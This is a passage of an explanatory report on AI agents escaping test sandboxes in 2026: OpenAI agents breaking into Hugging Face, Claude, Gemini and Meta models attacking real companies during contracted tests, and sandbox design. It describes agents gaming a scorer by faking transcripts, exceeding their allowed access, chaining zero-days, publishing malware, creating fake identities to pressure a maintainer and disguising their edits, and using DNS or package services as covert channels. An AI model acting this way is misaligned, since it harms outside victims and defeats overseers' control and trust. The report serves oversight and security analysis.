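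An unsolved task isn't necessarily impossible, and some tasks counted as solved may be impossible to solve as intended. According to Wijk and colleagues, the benchmark's makers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be attacked through the intended flaw. That would be at least 269 tasks, well over the 198 that were unsolved. The estimate may be too high, or models may have collected some of the flags by routes the makers didn't intend. OpenAI's scoring would have missed this because it never checked the route.

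An agent given an impossible task can report that it is stuck instead of breaking in, but OpenAI had trained the research model to keep going, and its agents rarely gave up. The longer OpenAI let an agent reason, the more likely it was to start probing its sandbox and end up on the board. Some of the agents had budgets far larger than OpenAI's customers can buy. The effects of difficulty and running time are hard to separate, because an agent stops once it solves its task but keeps searching until its budget runs out if the task is impossible.

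Training had also rewarded unwanted behaviour. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way into the place where the original was stored and copied it, and the scoring counted this as a success. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular time stamp, but the site had no such function. The agent took full control of the machine to change the time, and was also rewarded. OpenAI later reviewed the reasoning from one of the training runs behind the research model and found that this kind of probing had become more common as the run went on. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed roughly level, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

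OpenAI trained the research model during the weeks when the first message board and the route to the internet were open. When the tests restarted in July on a clean package service, with the old messages wiped, agents running on this model worked out a new way to leave notes. OpenAI had missed the warnings in May and left the board open, which probably taught the model to look for such holes. However, OpenAI thinks the idea of messaging came partly from the model's legitimate training in teamwork.

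The conditions behind the incident were less rare than OpenAI suggests. OpenAI attributes it to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistence over long periods, and messages from other agents. But the benchmark's makers had said that some tasks might be impossible, OpenAI had deliberately trained for persistence, and agents had been sending each other messages through the package service for two months. All three conditions had already combined in May, on a smaller scale, during the search for a missing file.

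### Were the agents after the answers?

OpenAI said the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online", and Hugging Face hosts many datasets, some of which might contain solutions. Hugging Face reached a similar view from its own records and described the whole intrusion as an attempt to cheat the evaluation.

Wijk and colleagues agree that it was cheating, but they think the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked. They had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It found interest in the scorer in 97 of them, and interest in solutions or in records of other agents' attempts in 89. When it had to pick a main motive, it chose the scorer for about 60 per cent and solutions or records for about 30 per cent. The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely, and they say the two motives were often hard to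 tell apart. For instance, a record of an earlier attempt might contain a solution and also show how the scorer had treated it.

The order of events favours their reading. Within hours of founding the main board, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could produce the right flag for any task without solving it and had little need for an answer key. They held back because they had concluded from the benchmark's published paper that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. Most of the large projects on the board were attempts to get past that check, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues reviewed contain small tests of faked records. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of these projects.

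Hundreds of agents broke into Hugging Face partly to defeat a transcript review that they had only read about. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI had never switched on any such review, and from 9 July an agent could have received full marks by submitting the flag it had calculated.

The difference in emphasis has practical consequences. If the agents wanted answers, keeping the answers off the internet would have removed most of the reason to attack. If they wanted to make a false result look genuine, any system that might hold information about the scoring becomes a target, however well the answers are hidden. The second motive would also be worse, because it would mean the agents were trying to deceive whatever was judging them. OpenAI's report does describe attempts to trick the evaluator, so the two accounts differ more in what they put first than in their facts. The investigators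 found very little sign that the agents were trying to deceive people, as opposed to automated checks.

### The four statements applied to this case

The agents clearly crossed barriers repeatedly. They got onto the internet in May and July, and they took over the package service once in June and twice in July. But nearly all of these crossings went through one product in one company's network, so they are clustered too. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, noted that JFrog's next release listed eight flaws credited to OpenAI, though the agents may not have used all eight.

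The attack on Hugging Face's servers had also ended a week before OpenAI knew that its agents were behind it. The attack's speed only partly explains why OpenAI was late. Two weeks passed between the alert of 27 June and the first leak from Hugging Face. On the day of the alert, the responders understood fairly well what they were looking at but misjudged it, and they could have made the same mistake with a slower intruder.

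The rising curves in OpenAI's review of its training are the closest thing to evidence of a widening gap, but they cover only one training run of one model.

Commentators disagreed most about the cause. The break-in required previously unknown flaws. OpenAI had restricted internet access, and on 9 July the network controls blocked an agent until it found a flaw that no engineer had known to fix. An agent that could not find such flaws would have been stuck there. It is less clear how much of the difference between models comes from ability. The research model did most of the damage although it is about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, so its training may matter more than its raw capability. Nobody outside OpenAI can compare the models' rates of damage without knowing how many agents of each model the company launched.

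The break-in could not have happened without the missed warnings either. On 5 July OpenAI knew that its agents had taken over the package service, but it put a repaired copy of the service back within their reach. If it had kept the hacking tests off until agents had no access to the service, they could not have used its remaining flaws. OpenAI began cutting off that access on 20 July. Stopping the 27 June run would not have been enough by itself, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to later runs and used other flaws.

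## The other escapes disclosed in 2026

OpenAI had tried to seal off the agents that broke into Hugging Face, but in most of the other escapes disclosed in 2026, the way out was already open. Seven of those escapes happened in tests run by one contractor.

### The tests at Irregular

Irregular is a security company that builds and runs hacking tests for AI developers before they release a model. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have disclosed hacking incidents in tests that Irregular oversaw, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*.

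Anthropic has published the most about its cases, which all had the same set-up. Claude got a fictional scenario and had to retrieve a flag from a target machine, as in OpenAI's test. The prompt said, incorrectly, that Claude had no internet access, and it did not list the systems Claude was allowed to attack. Anthropic ran the tests without the classifiers and monitoring that come with its products, but the models still had their safety training. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

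In the case that Anthropic first judged to have the most serious impact, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's web domain. In four separate runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional company, found the real one online and attacked it. It took credentials, got into a database with several hundred rows of live data, and deleted records. In all four runs, the model eventually acknowledged in its reasoning that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In two of them, it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise.

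Claude Mythos 5 found a document in its fictional company with instructions for new staff to install a software package that did not exist. It wrote a malicious package with that name and tried to publish it on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. It needed an email address to create an account, and getting one seemed to require a phone number. The model failed to find money for a phone number but eventually got an email address another way. The package stayed online for about an hour before PyPI's own security systems removed it, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware, and Mythos 5 used that company's leaked credentials to get into its database.

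Early in the run, Mythos 5 had reasoned that on the real internet this would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then dismissed this concern, partly because the systems showed a date in 2026, which it took as proof that the scenario was staged.

In the third case, an internal research model also could not reach its fictional target, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the machine was not part of the exercise. The fourth case is the oldest, from January, and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to Hindustan Times, the model tried to abort its task, could not, and then entered a third party's system and read a user's personal information. Anthropic found this case in August while collecting transcripts for METR and announced it on 9 September, as Infosecurity Magazine reported.

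In July Anthropic called the cases "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software around a model). By September it thought it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Its staff had restarted Mythos 5 at various points in the transcript and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of Mythos 5, shown the same outputs without the preceding context, were also much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic now describes two faults in the models, recklessness and biased reasoning that favours whatever lets the task continue. Opus 4.7 did somewhat better in one respect, because added clues that nobody had authorised the attack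 made it much less likely to go ahead.

Much less is public about the other companies' cases. In May, Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems, in one case by guessing passwords and in the other two by using credentials it had found in a public repository, according to Republic World's *Google Gemini Hacked 3 Companies in Cybersecurity Test*. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said that the model thought the sites were within the scope of its test and that it stopped hacking each time. That is a better record than Claude's, but three cases are weak evidence of how often Gemini would stop again. Anthropic's research model had also stopped, yet it usually carried on when Anthropic replayed that moment.

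Meta said that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service" and blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, in a statement carried by The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). One of Mann's unnamed sources in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* said that the model had also changed the victim's internal systems. OpenAI has acknowledged that one of its models did something similar in an Irregular test.

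These cases probably came to light through one chain of events. Anthropic searched its logs and told Irregular on 27 July what it had found, and Irregular says it notified all the relevant AI companies in late July.

### AISI's deliberate connection

AISI had deliberately connected its agents to the internet so that they could download tools. The sandbox worked, in that no agent tried to break into AISI's other systems. The problems all occurred outside AISI.

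In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, where anyone can propose changes to the code. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve its change. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused the code. The agent also sent files and messages to real people, and left instructions where it reasoned that other people's AI coding tools might find and follow them. A member of the public who received suspicious code rightly opened it in an isolated environment.

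AISI found no resulting harm but wrote that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow". Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* describes the Mythos 5 episode as the clearest example the institute had seen of an agent deceiving a real person without being told to. The institute still used the phrase "potentially deceptive" because it could not be certain when the agent understood that its targets were real. An agent that thought it was alone in a simulation would have had little reason to disguise its edits, but an agent could also disguise them as part of playing a hacker against characters it took to be fictional.

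AISI's staff had also made errors in some of the task prompts, which led the agent to think it could not succeed without going beyond the intended scope. These errors don't fully explain the misbehavior, because in other runs the agent had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly and misbehaved anyway. The law firm Pinsent Masons noted that, according to the technical report, AISI also had not told the agents what they must not do online.

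In its own four cases, Anthropic found no sign that Claude had tried to hide what it was doing. Its September assessment did not cover the AISI runs, in which the same Mythos 5 model altered traces of its activity, so the assessment alone gives a milder picture of the model.

### Gemini agents at Epoch AI's website

In the most detailed case from the last months of the year, the AI safety company Trajectory Labs was testing how agents behave when told never to stop or give up, rather than their ability to hack. It asked them for the official answers to nonexistent problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI. According to GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?*, the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon with the developer interface's built-in safeguards switched on. Epoch has not independently verified which model was used and relies on Trajectory's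 account.

On 20 October about 40 agents began searching Epoch's live website for administrator credentials and evaluation records. Epoch's staff noticed the traffic and opened a channel for the agents to write to them. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini*, the agents made 36,411 requests and sent 487 messages in three hours, sometimes posing as Epoch employees. They also tried standard attacks on the site's database.

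Epoch learned the next day that the agents were Trajectory's, and the two organisations agreed to continue the tests on a local copy of the site. Several agents kept looking for the real site and got round successive network restrictions that Trajectory imposed. They also used a store of software packages as a shared message board, much as OpenAI's agents had done in the spring. Different companies had trained the two groups of models, so this behaviour is unlikely to be specific to OpenAI's training. Trajectory suspended the tests on 2 November. It has admitted that it did not ask Epoch's permission beforehand and should have had more protections. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* counts three events in October and reports that the agents accessed no private data.

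Other reports are less substantial. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them, so nothing escaped. OpenAI suspects that the behaviour came from training meant to make models resist prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in text that a model reads). Axios mentioned in August that agents at Moonshot AI, the maker of the Kimi K3 model, had broken out of containment, but gave no details. Anthropic says that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, had used low-level access to running programs to search for users' credentials. The company considers this a less severe case of the recklessness that Mythos 5 later showed.

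### The cases side by side

The table adds the Hugging Face break-in for comparison and leaves out OpenAI's case at Irregular, for which the accounts above give no details. A dash marks a point they do not establish.

| Date (2026) | Model and setting | Safeguards | Barrier | Reason to know it was out of bounds | Harm | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Early Claude Opus 4.6, Irregular test | Off | Left open by mistake | It had tried to abort the task | Entered an outside system, read a user's personal data | Anthropic, in August |
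| April to July | Claude Opus 4.7, Irregular test | Off | Left open by mistake | Recognised a real company, assumed it was in scope | Took credentials and user data, deleted records | Anthropic, in July |
| April to July | Claude Mythos 5, Irregular test | Off | Left open by mistake | Strong evidence, which it reasoned away | Malware ran on 15 systems; entered a security firm's database | Anthropic, in July |
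| April to July | Anthropic research model, Irregular test | Off | Left open by mistake | Good evidence, which it misread for most of the run | Broke into a company's application | Anthropic, in July |
| May | Google Gemini, Irregular test | — | Left open by mistake | Took the sites to be in scope, according to Google | Entered three companies' systems | Irregular told the AI companies in late July |
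| Before 30 July | Meta Muse Spark 1.1, Irregular test | Reduced | Left open by mistake | — | Entered a company's systems and, by one account, changed them | Irregular told the AI companies in late July |
| 25 to 28 July | Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, AISI test | Classifiers off | Opened on purpose | Mixed evidence; one agent disguised its activity | None found | AISI's security team |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon agents, Trajectory Labs test | On | Open at first; agents got round later limits | Trajectory had blocked the way to the site | No private data accessed | Epoch AI |
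| July | OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | Off | Broken, with the help of zero-days | Agents wrote that it was unauthorised | Copied credentials, private data and source code | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |

The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) described Meta's safeguards as "reduced" in a letter asking how the company authorises weaker guardrails during testing.

### Human error or capability

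The barrier column supports the view that human error was to blame. In six of the nine rows, somebody at Irregular, or between Irregular and its customers, failed to close a connection. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. The break-ins were mostly unsophisticated, relying on weak or guessed passwords and credentials left in public places. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, told a Bloomberg event in November that the fix was "actually very straightforward" and took less than a day.

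But the six rows largely reflect one mistake. Irregular says that models from several customers targeted the same real domain, which shared a name with its fictional company. So the rows are good evidence that one firm's set-up was bad, but rather weak evidence of how careful the industry is in general. Adding up the victims could also count one company more than once.

The argument that capability mattered rests on what the models did once they had internet access. AISI had judged open access an acceptable risk with earlier generations of models. It gave newer models the same kind of access, and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. Irregular made a similar admission when it argued that its case showed nothing notable about any particular model, because most frontier models would have found the real domain easy to exploit. That may well mean Opus 4.7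 is not unusually dangerous, but it also means that most leading models can now break into a poorly defended company.

These incidents seem to have depended more on persistence than on exceptional ability. Guessing a password takes little skill, but scanning 9,000 targets, or working through a series of obstacles to get a PyPI account, requires a system that can follow a plan for many hours. Irregular noticed that the trouble usually began late, often hundreds of steps into a simulation. A model that loses track of its plan after 50 steps would not get that far.

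Security people who build agents are less impressed. Evan Peña, a co-founder of the startup Armadin, told Axios that one of his firm's agents had tried to break out of its virtual machine during a basic exercise because it reasoned that the flag might be reachable from outside. "The thing's relentless, it's going to want to win at all costs," he said. His firm learned to add rules and context. This partly supports the human-error side, because Armadin's engineers apparently knew of the problem and dealt with it, but it doesn't show that a weaker agent would have tried to break out.

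Irregular probably has the data to compare weaker and stronger models in the same faulty environment, because its tests usually include a baseline model alongside the one a customer plans to release. Its post-mortem does not include this comparison.

The choice between error and capability also leaves out a model's willingness to act in ways it shouldn't. That willingness had varied widely between models in Anthropic's simulated coding tasks, and it varied again when Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time. However, the models did harm only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is cautious about how far the result applies to real systems.

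These distinctions sort the cases fairly well, though some cases involve both human error and the model's own behaviour or capability. The Gemini case of May and the Muse Spark case look mostly like human error, judging by the little their makers have said. The start of the Opus 4.7 case does too, but a firewall setting can't explain why a model would attack a company it recognised as real. Among the open-door cases, the two Mythos 5 episodes fit the human-error account least well. People did open the way, by accident at Irregular and on purpose at AISI, but neither an open port nor a sloppy prompt explains the fake identities or the search for money to pay for a phone number. Hugging Face is the clearest case for capability, because the agents needed previously unknown flaws to get out, even if OpenAI's missed warnings gave them the time.

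The Epoch case doesn't fit either label well. The product's own safeguards were on, and nobody had misconfigured a sandbox. Trajectory showed poor judgement in setting an impossible task, forbidding the agents to quit and pointing them at somebody else's website. But the agents also got past restrictions added in response to their actions, which is hard to blame on anyone's carelessness. Of the cases in the table, this one should most worry companies that assume such escapes stop when testing ends, though most customers don't tell a model never to give up.

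### Irregular's defence

In August, Irregular published a post-mortem, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, which concentrates on the test with the unlucky company name. The test measured whether a model could help a malicious employee access sensitive data. The engineers had picked a company name they thought was not in use. They had given the model the internal addresses of the simulated target, and in the vast majority of runs it stayed within them.

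Irregular's main argument for controlled internet access in tests is that real attackers use the internet to look up their victims, download tools and search for leaked passwords. A test without any of this could make a model look less dangerous than it would be in a criminal's hands, and a developer could then release the model with too little protection. The company therefore considers controlled access "at times critical for realistic evaluations", even though it may let a model get beyond its boundaries. AISI also holds that some hacking abilities are best tested with controlled access to realistic online environments.

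Irregular also argues that such incidents are hard to detect because its tests involve so much hacking by design that ordinary monitoring tools raise alarms about nearly everything, including what the model is supposed to be doing. By its count, the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. The company's results are typically due in 48 to 72 hours, and Lahav later named time pressure as one of the causes.

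Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that there was "a lot of marketing spin" in Irregular's postmortem (*Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*). He objected to the claim that all the disclosures go back to one underlying issue and are "not materially separate incidents", saying that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". The post itself later describes internet access as related to many different incidents at several organisations. Anthropic's account also partly supports him, because it describes three incidents in July, each with a different fictional scenario.

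Woodward also counted three different explanations from Irregular for the clash of names. The company called it human oversight, then said the real domain was too obscure for a check to find, then warned that new domains keep appearing after a test has been written. One promised remedy, checking the names again before each run, would directly address only the last of these. On the point about monitoring, Justin Elze, chief technology officer of the security consultancy TrustedSec, said, "Seems like a problem you would have solved before offering your testing services."

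The realism argument is a good one for access that testers grant knowingly, limit and watch, but it doesn't excuse what happened at Irregular. The access there was accidental, even though it did not exist according to the prompts, and nobody was watching for what followed. Lahav himself says that the "isolation guards were not set up as they were intended".

AISI found that internet access caused problems even when it was granted deliberately, and its response concedes part of the critics' case. It still wants realistic tests, but it is building finer network controls into its hacking tests and will require testers to justify internet access each time. Realism has another drawback that Irregular does not discuss. Test designers fill their fictional companies with convincing detail, so a model can't tell from a convincing target that it has left the exercise. More realistic tests therefore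 make a model more reliant on being told the limits of the exercise, and the prompts in Anthropic's four cases did not state them. Anthropic thinks that a clear statement of what was in and out of scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. Including one would not have made the tests less realistic, since human testers also work from such lists.

### What companies leave out

The table includes only incidents that someone chose to publish or failed to keep secret. Google knew of its case by late July, if Irregular's account of notifying the AI companies is right, but the Wall Street Journal did not make it public until 18 September. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) notes that Google had until then been one of the few leading developers without a disclosed lapse. According to *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity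 Test* (ETV Bharat, 2026), Google said it had no need to announce the matter because its safety checks had worked as intended. By that standard, a company would not have to disclose that its model had broken into three outside firms, as long as the model stopped afterwards.

Irregular's post-mortem had the same gap. The company wrote in August that it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", but Google had not disclosed its case at the time. Irregular has not given a total number of incidents either. The Information made Meta's case public, and Meta then confirmed it to Fortune (2026).

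This skews any comparison between companies. Anthropic fills four rows and shares a fifth, largely because it went back through its old test transcripts and published what it found. A company that searched less, or applied Google's standard for announcements, would have a shorter record with the same models. A follow-up letter published by the Office of Representative Casar still criticizes Anthropic for declining to give members of Congress information they had asked for. California alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. If that is true, most of OpenAI's cases are missing from any table based on detailed public accounts.

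The disclosed escapes may be more or less serious than the undisclosed ones. Companies may hold back their worst cases because of lawsuits and customers, but they may also have dozens of dull cases they never wrote up, in which an agent reached an outside address and nothing followed. In November, Axios, citing more than two dozen sources, reported that some unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI had concealed how they reached their answers and had at times been impossible to control in tests. This account comes second-hand from IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*, and the sources are anonymous, so it doesn't qualify for a row in the table. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Seven of the nine rows support this, since they come from tests that companies or their contractors ran before release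 or on models that outsiders could not use in that form.

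## Sandboxes and network limits

In eight of the nine cases in the table, the agents could reach the internet from the start because somebody had granted access or failed to block it. Those cases show that people often leave sandboxes open, but they provide little evidence of how well a closed one holds. The main evidence on closed sandboxes comes from OpenAI's agents, which got out through a service their sandbox was meant to use.

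### What isolation depends on

Programmers used sandboxes long before there were AI agents, to run code they had no reason to trust. *Application Sandboxing* (Krzyzanowski, 2020) gives the example of games by unknown developers. Isolation is attractive because nobody has to understand the program. If the limits hold, the program can damage only what is inside them, whether it is malicious or badly written. The same should be true of an AI model whose goals nobody can determine.

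But the limits hold only if the barrier's software has no flaw the agent can exploit, every service the agent is allowed to use is as well guarded as the barrier, and nobody has left a path open.

Sandboxes differ in how much software they share with the host machine. A container, the lighter kind, shares the host's kernel (the core of its operating system), so a single kernel flaw can let an agent out. A virtual machine has its own kernel, which gives the agent more to get through. OpenAI reported that on 19 July its agents escaped a container by using an already public flaw in the Linux kernel. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, complains in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026) that the company had rebuilt its package service earlier that month without fixing a kernel flaw that was weeks old. Schneier (2026) reported in *Using a VM to Contain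 an AI Agent* that tests in 2026 found ordinary virtual machines also inadequate against the strongest cyber-capable models.

Permitted services are often newer and less tested than the barrier. In May, Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reported that the standard isolation software had held in all of the company's agent products, and that the failures were in parts its own engineers had built around it. A filter that one company wrote last year hasn't been through the years of attacks and fixes that widely used isolation software has.

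OpenAI warns that several seemingly unrelated changes, made over days or weeks, can combine to open a gap. A gap can also appear when a program acts too early. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders told Anthropic about three flaws in Claude Code that took effect before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, the program acted on a project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the project.

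A sandbox can also become inadequate during a run. In *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026), Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, faults OpenAI for assessing its model only at the start of the test. He thinks testers should reassess the risk, and whether to continue, each time an agent gains a new capability.

### Direct and indirect access

An agent has direct internet access if its sandbox can open a connection to an outside address. It has indirect access if the sandbox can't, but the agent can get another system to connect for it. OpenAI's agents had only indirect access in July, through the package service.

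Indirect access is easy to miss because a test of direct access doesn't detect it. An engineer who tried to open a web page from inside one of those sandboxes would have failed and might have concluded that the sandbox was sealed. The package service needed internet access to fetch packages, so a request from it to an outside address might not have looked odd.

Engineers can look for indirect routes by drawing each system as a point, with an arrow to every system it can send requests to. Direct access is an arrow from the sandbox to the internet, and indirect access is any longer chain of arrows that ends there. If a sandbox can reach five services, and each of those can reach five other systems connected to the internet, blocking direct access still leaves 25 chains. Most of them may be useless to an agent, because every system along the way needs some function or flaw that makes it pass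 requests on, but somebody has to check them. OpenAI now lists shared services, cloud infrastructure and private network links among the places where such routes can go unnoticed.

Data can also leave a sandbox through an approved address. Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, has to contact Anthropic's servers to work, so its sandbox allowed that traffic. An outside researcher showed that hidden instructions in a file could make Claude send a user's documents to an attacker's account on those servers. "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated," Anthropic wrote. The company now thinks of approving an address as permitting everything that can be done there, and its filter passes only requests that carry the session's own credentials.

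In a September commentary on AI safety and security, Alderson accuses OpenAI of a similar mistake. He says it approved all of a cloud storage service's addresses and assumed that blocking one type of web request would stop agents from sending data out. He concedes that OpenAI has not explained why it chose those settings.

Attacks can also come in through shared services. Starting on 9 July, an agent made the package service fetch an item from an outside account and store it under the name of a trusted one, so that its target machine would run it. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine ran it.

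Another indirect route turned up in September. Green notes that OpenAI paused further training of its latest internal model after catching an agent using DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, to reach an outside chatbot. Address lookup is so basic to a network that people can easily overlook it as a connection to the outside.

### OpenAI's redesign

On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI repaired the flaw that staff had just found. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed on 6 July, but agents reached the internet again less than two days later.

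After 20 July the company removed the package service from this research environment. Its new design assumes that an agent may take over any single machine or service, perhaps through an unknown flaw.

The new design requires high-risk or untrusted code to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines. One set of network controls applies at the sandbox and a separate set covers the whole cluster of machines around it, so an agent that takes over its sandbox should still face the outer limit. Further controls are meant to stop a compromised service from changing its own network limits. OpenAI had reason to add these, because on 19 July agents used stolen credentials to open new entry points from the internet, which may have exposed part of its research systems.

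OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that agents can still reach. It bars high-risk work from direct and indirect internet access, except through a service that supplies saved copies of web content. Other research can use that service to fetch live pages, but only case by case. The company is also building tools that use its own models to attack the environment regularly and check that the limits still work. In August, its existing security teams were still doing this testing, and the continuous, automated version was unfinished.

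The cached web service deserves the closest attention, because agents used a service of this kind at OpenAI in May to write to Hugging Face's site. Returning saved copies sends nothing out for the agent, but fetching live pages does, so the protection depends on how strictly OpenAI separates the two. The DNS case involved the kind of route the design is supposed to close, but it does not prove that the finished design fails, since much of the work was still under way in August.

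How much the second set of controls adds depends on whether the two fail separately. Take a hypothetical case in which each layer fails once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, both layers fail together once in 10,000 attempts (1/100 × 1/100). Now suppose that some shared weakness defeats both at once in one attempt in 500. With s for the chance of the shared failure and p for the chance that each layer fails by itself, the chance that both fail is

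s + (1 − s) × p² = 0.002 + 0.998 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0021,

or about once in 480. (The exact figure is 476, or 484 if the shared failures are already part of each layer's once in 100.)

The shared weakness now accounts for about 95 per cent of the joint failures. Making each layer ten times as reliable would hardly help, because both would still fail together about once in 500 attempts. Halving the shared weakness would cut the rate to about once in 910. So it is usually better to look for what the layers have in common, such as an administrator account that controls both or the same unpatched software. The engineers who set up both layers may also share a mistaken belief about what a service can do.

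This arithmetic is valid only if failures happen by chance, but agents search for flaws and may tell one another what they find. A failure rate of one in 480 would produce about 21 failures in 10,000 independent attempts. If the agents can exchange messages, hundreds more failures could follow the first.

### Whether sandboxing is enough

Isolation attracts more complaints than other control measures partly because every escape is by definition a failure of isolation. If a classifier misses a dangerous request but the sandbox holds, the public may never hear about it. People also don't report the runs in which a sandbox worked.

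TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion column by the chief executive of the software company Coder, argues that OpenAI's sandbox failed because it was badly built, and that the real problem is telling good sandboxes from bad ones. The column recommends a draft scale from March 2026 that scores seven layers separately, including the network, the file system and credentials. For strength, a layer gets 0 if nothing enforces the limit, 1 if the program inside can ignore it, 2 if the program can't get round it but an operator could change it, 3 if the kernel enforces it irreversibly, and 4 if it is structural.

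A standard like this would help, because without one it is too easy to say, after any sandbox fails, that it was badly built. But scoring the layers of a single sandbox could still miss an indirect route through a service outside it. OpenAI's agents also used previously unknown flaws, which a check of the settings would not have found. The column is more persuasive on design, because OpenAI could have kept the agents from reaching a service with an internet connection, as it did after the attack.

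Green writes that he is mostly trying to "referee arguments made by others", and the facts he sets out give some support both to people who doubt that any sandbox will hold and to people who blame OpenAI. The agents chained together zero-days in the only exit they were allowed, but OpenAI's staff had also not acted on the warning in May. Green thinks the known cases may be "just the tip of the iceberg", because outside investigators are still finding traces of agents on public websites.

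Some of the disagreement is about what a sandbox has to achieve. In *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*, Liron Shapira, who fears that AI could wipe out humanity, debates the question with Zack Korman, a security entrepreneur. Korman is the more optimistic, yet he has written a post called "3 reasons sandboxing won't secure your AI agent". He is optimistic because he expects there to be several layers of defence and expects people to survive a failure: "then we get an opportunity to stop things." He therefore sees a sandbox as useful even if it only limits the damage or gives people time to respond. Shapira doubts that anybody is in a position to stop things, and thinks humanity could fail to survive even one failure with a sufficiently powerful system.

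From the public accounts, it is not clear that any of the escapes in the table would have happened in an environment with no direct or indirect route to the internet. This is a good argument for sealing test environments properly, but it is weaker evidence about future models, which may find routes that today's engineers have not thought of.

A forum commenter, deepy, worries that better sandboxes could make things worse. OpenAI's proposed pause seemed to depend on fixing security, not on making the models better aligned, so a quick fix would let the company go on to more dangerous models. This criticism is about how OpenAI uses the time, and leaky sandboxes would not make the company any safer.

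### Physical separation and its costs

Some security specialists would go further and make outbound traffic impossible. One of them, Keirstead, asked in an interview with The Stack why OpenAI had not done this. He said it is standard practice in high-security tests to put the sandbox behind a "hardware data diode", which lets data through in one direction only. An agent that needed a package would ask outside operators, human or AI, who would put it where the agent could read but not change it.

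Physical separation is the strongest form of isolation because an agent can't exploit a connection that doesn't exist. But people still have to decide which packages go in and collect the results, and a persuasive agent could try to influence them, as in the old thought experiments about a boxed AI and its guard. Agents in separate runs may also be able to coordinate through shared offline services. The commenter deepy thinks careful design should mostly prevent this, since agents only need read access to those services.

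OpenHands' *Agent Sandboxing* proposes a cheaper version called an air-gapped runtime. The operator copies only the packages it needs into a private store, replaces outside services with local imitations, and uses a firewall to block all traffic to unapproved addresses. OpenHands, which sells agent software, says that if the store is compromised, the agent fails but does not escape. But one of the products it suggests for the store is Artifactory, which OpenAI was using, so this claim is true only if the store has no outside connection of its own.

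Strict isolation makes agents slower and less useful, and Irregular argues that it makes hacking tests less realistic. It can also give agents a reason to attack the barrier. OpenAI found that agents probed their surroundings particularly often when the tools or internet access they expected were missing or broken. Testers who cut off internet access should therefore check that each task can still be done without it, since persistent agents that run out of useful options may start probing the sandbox.

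Isolation also causes problems for users and administrators. Business customers asked Anthropic why their security software could not monitor what Claude was doing in Cowork. The virtual machine that isolated Claude also kept that software out. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but these don't provide live monitoring. The first version of Cowork also became unusable whenever its virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the part that runs the agent outside the virtual machine and left only the code the agent executes inside. Anthropic says this made little difference to security.

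Sandboxes can also make agents more convenient to use. When Anthropic added one to Claude Code, requests for the user's permission fell by 84 per cent because the agent could do much more without asking.

### Once people are using the model

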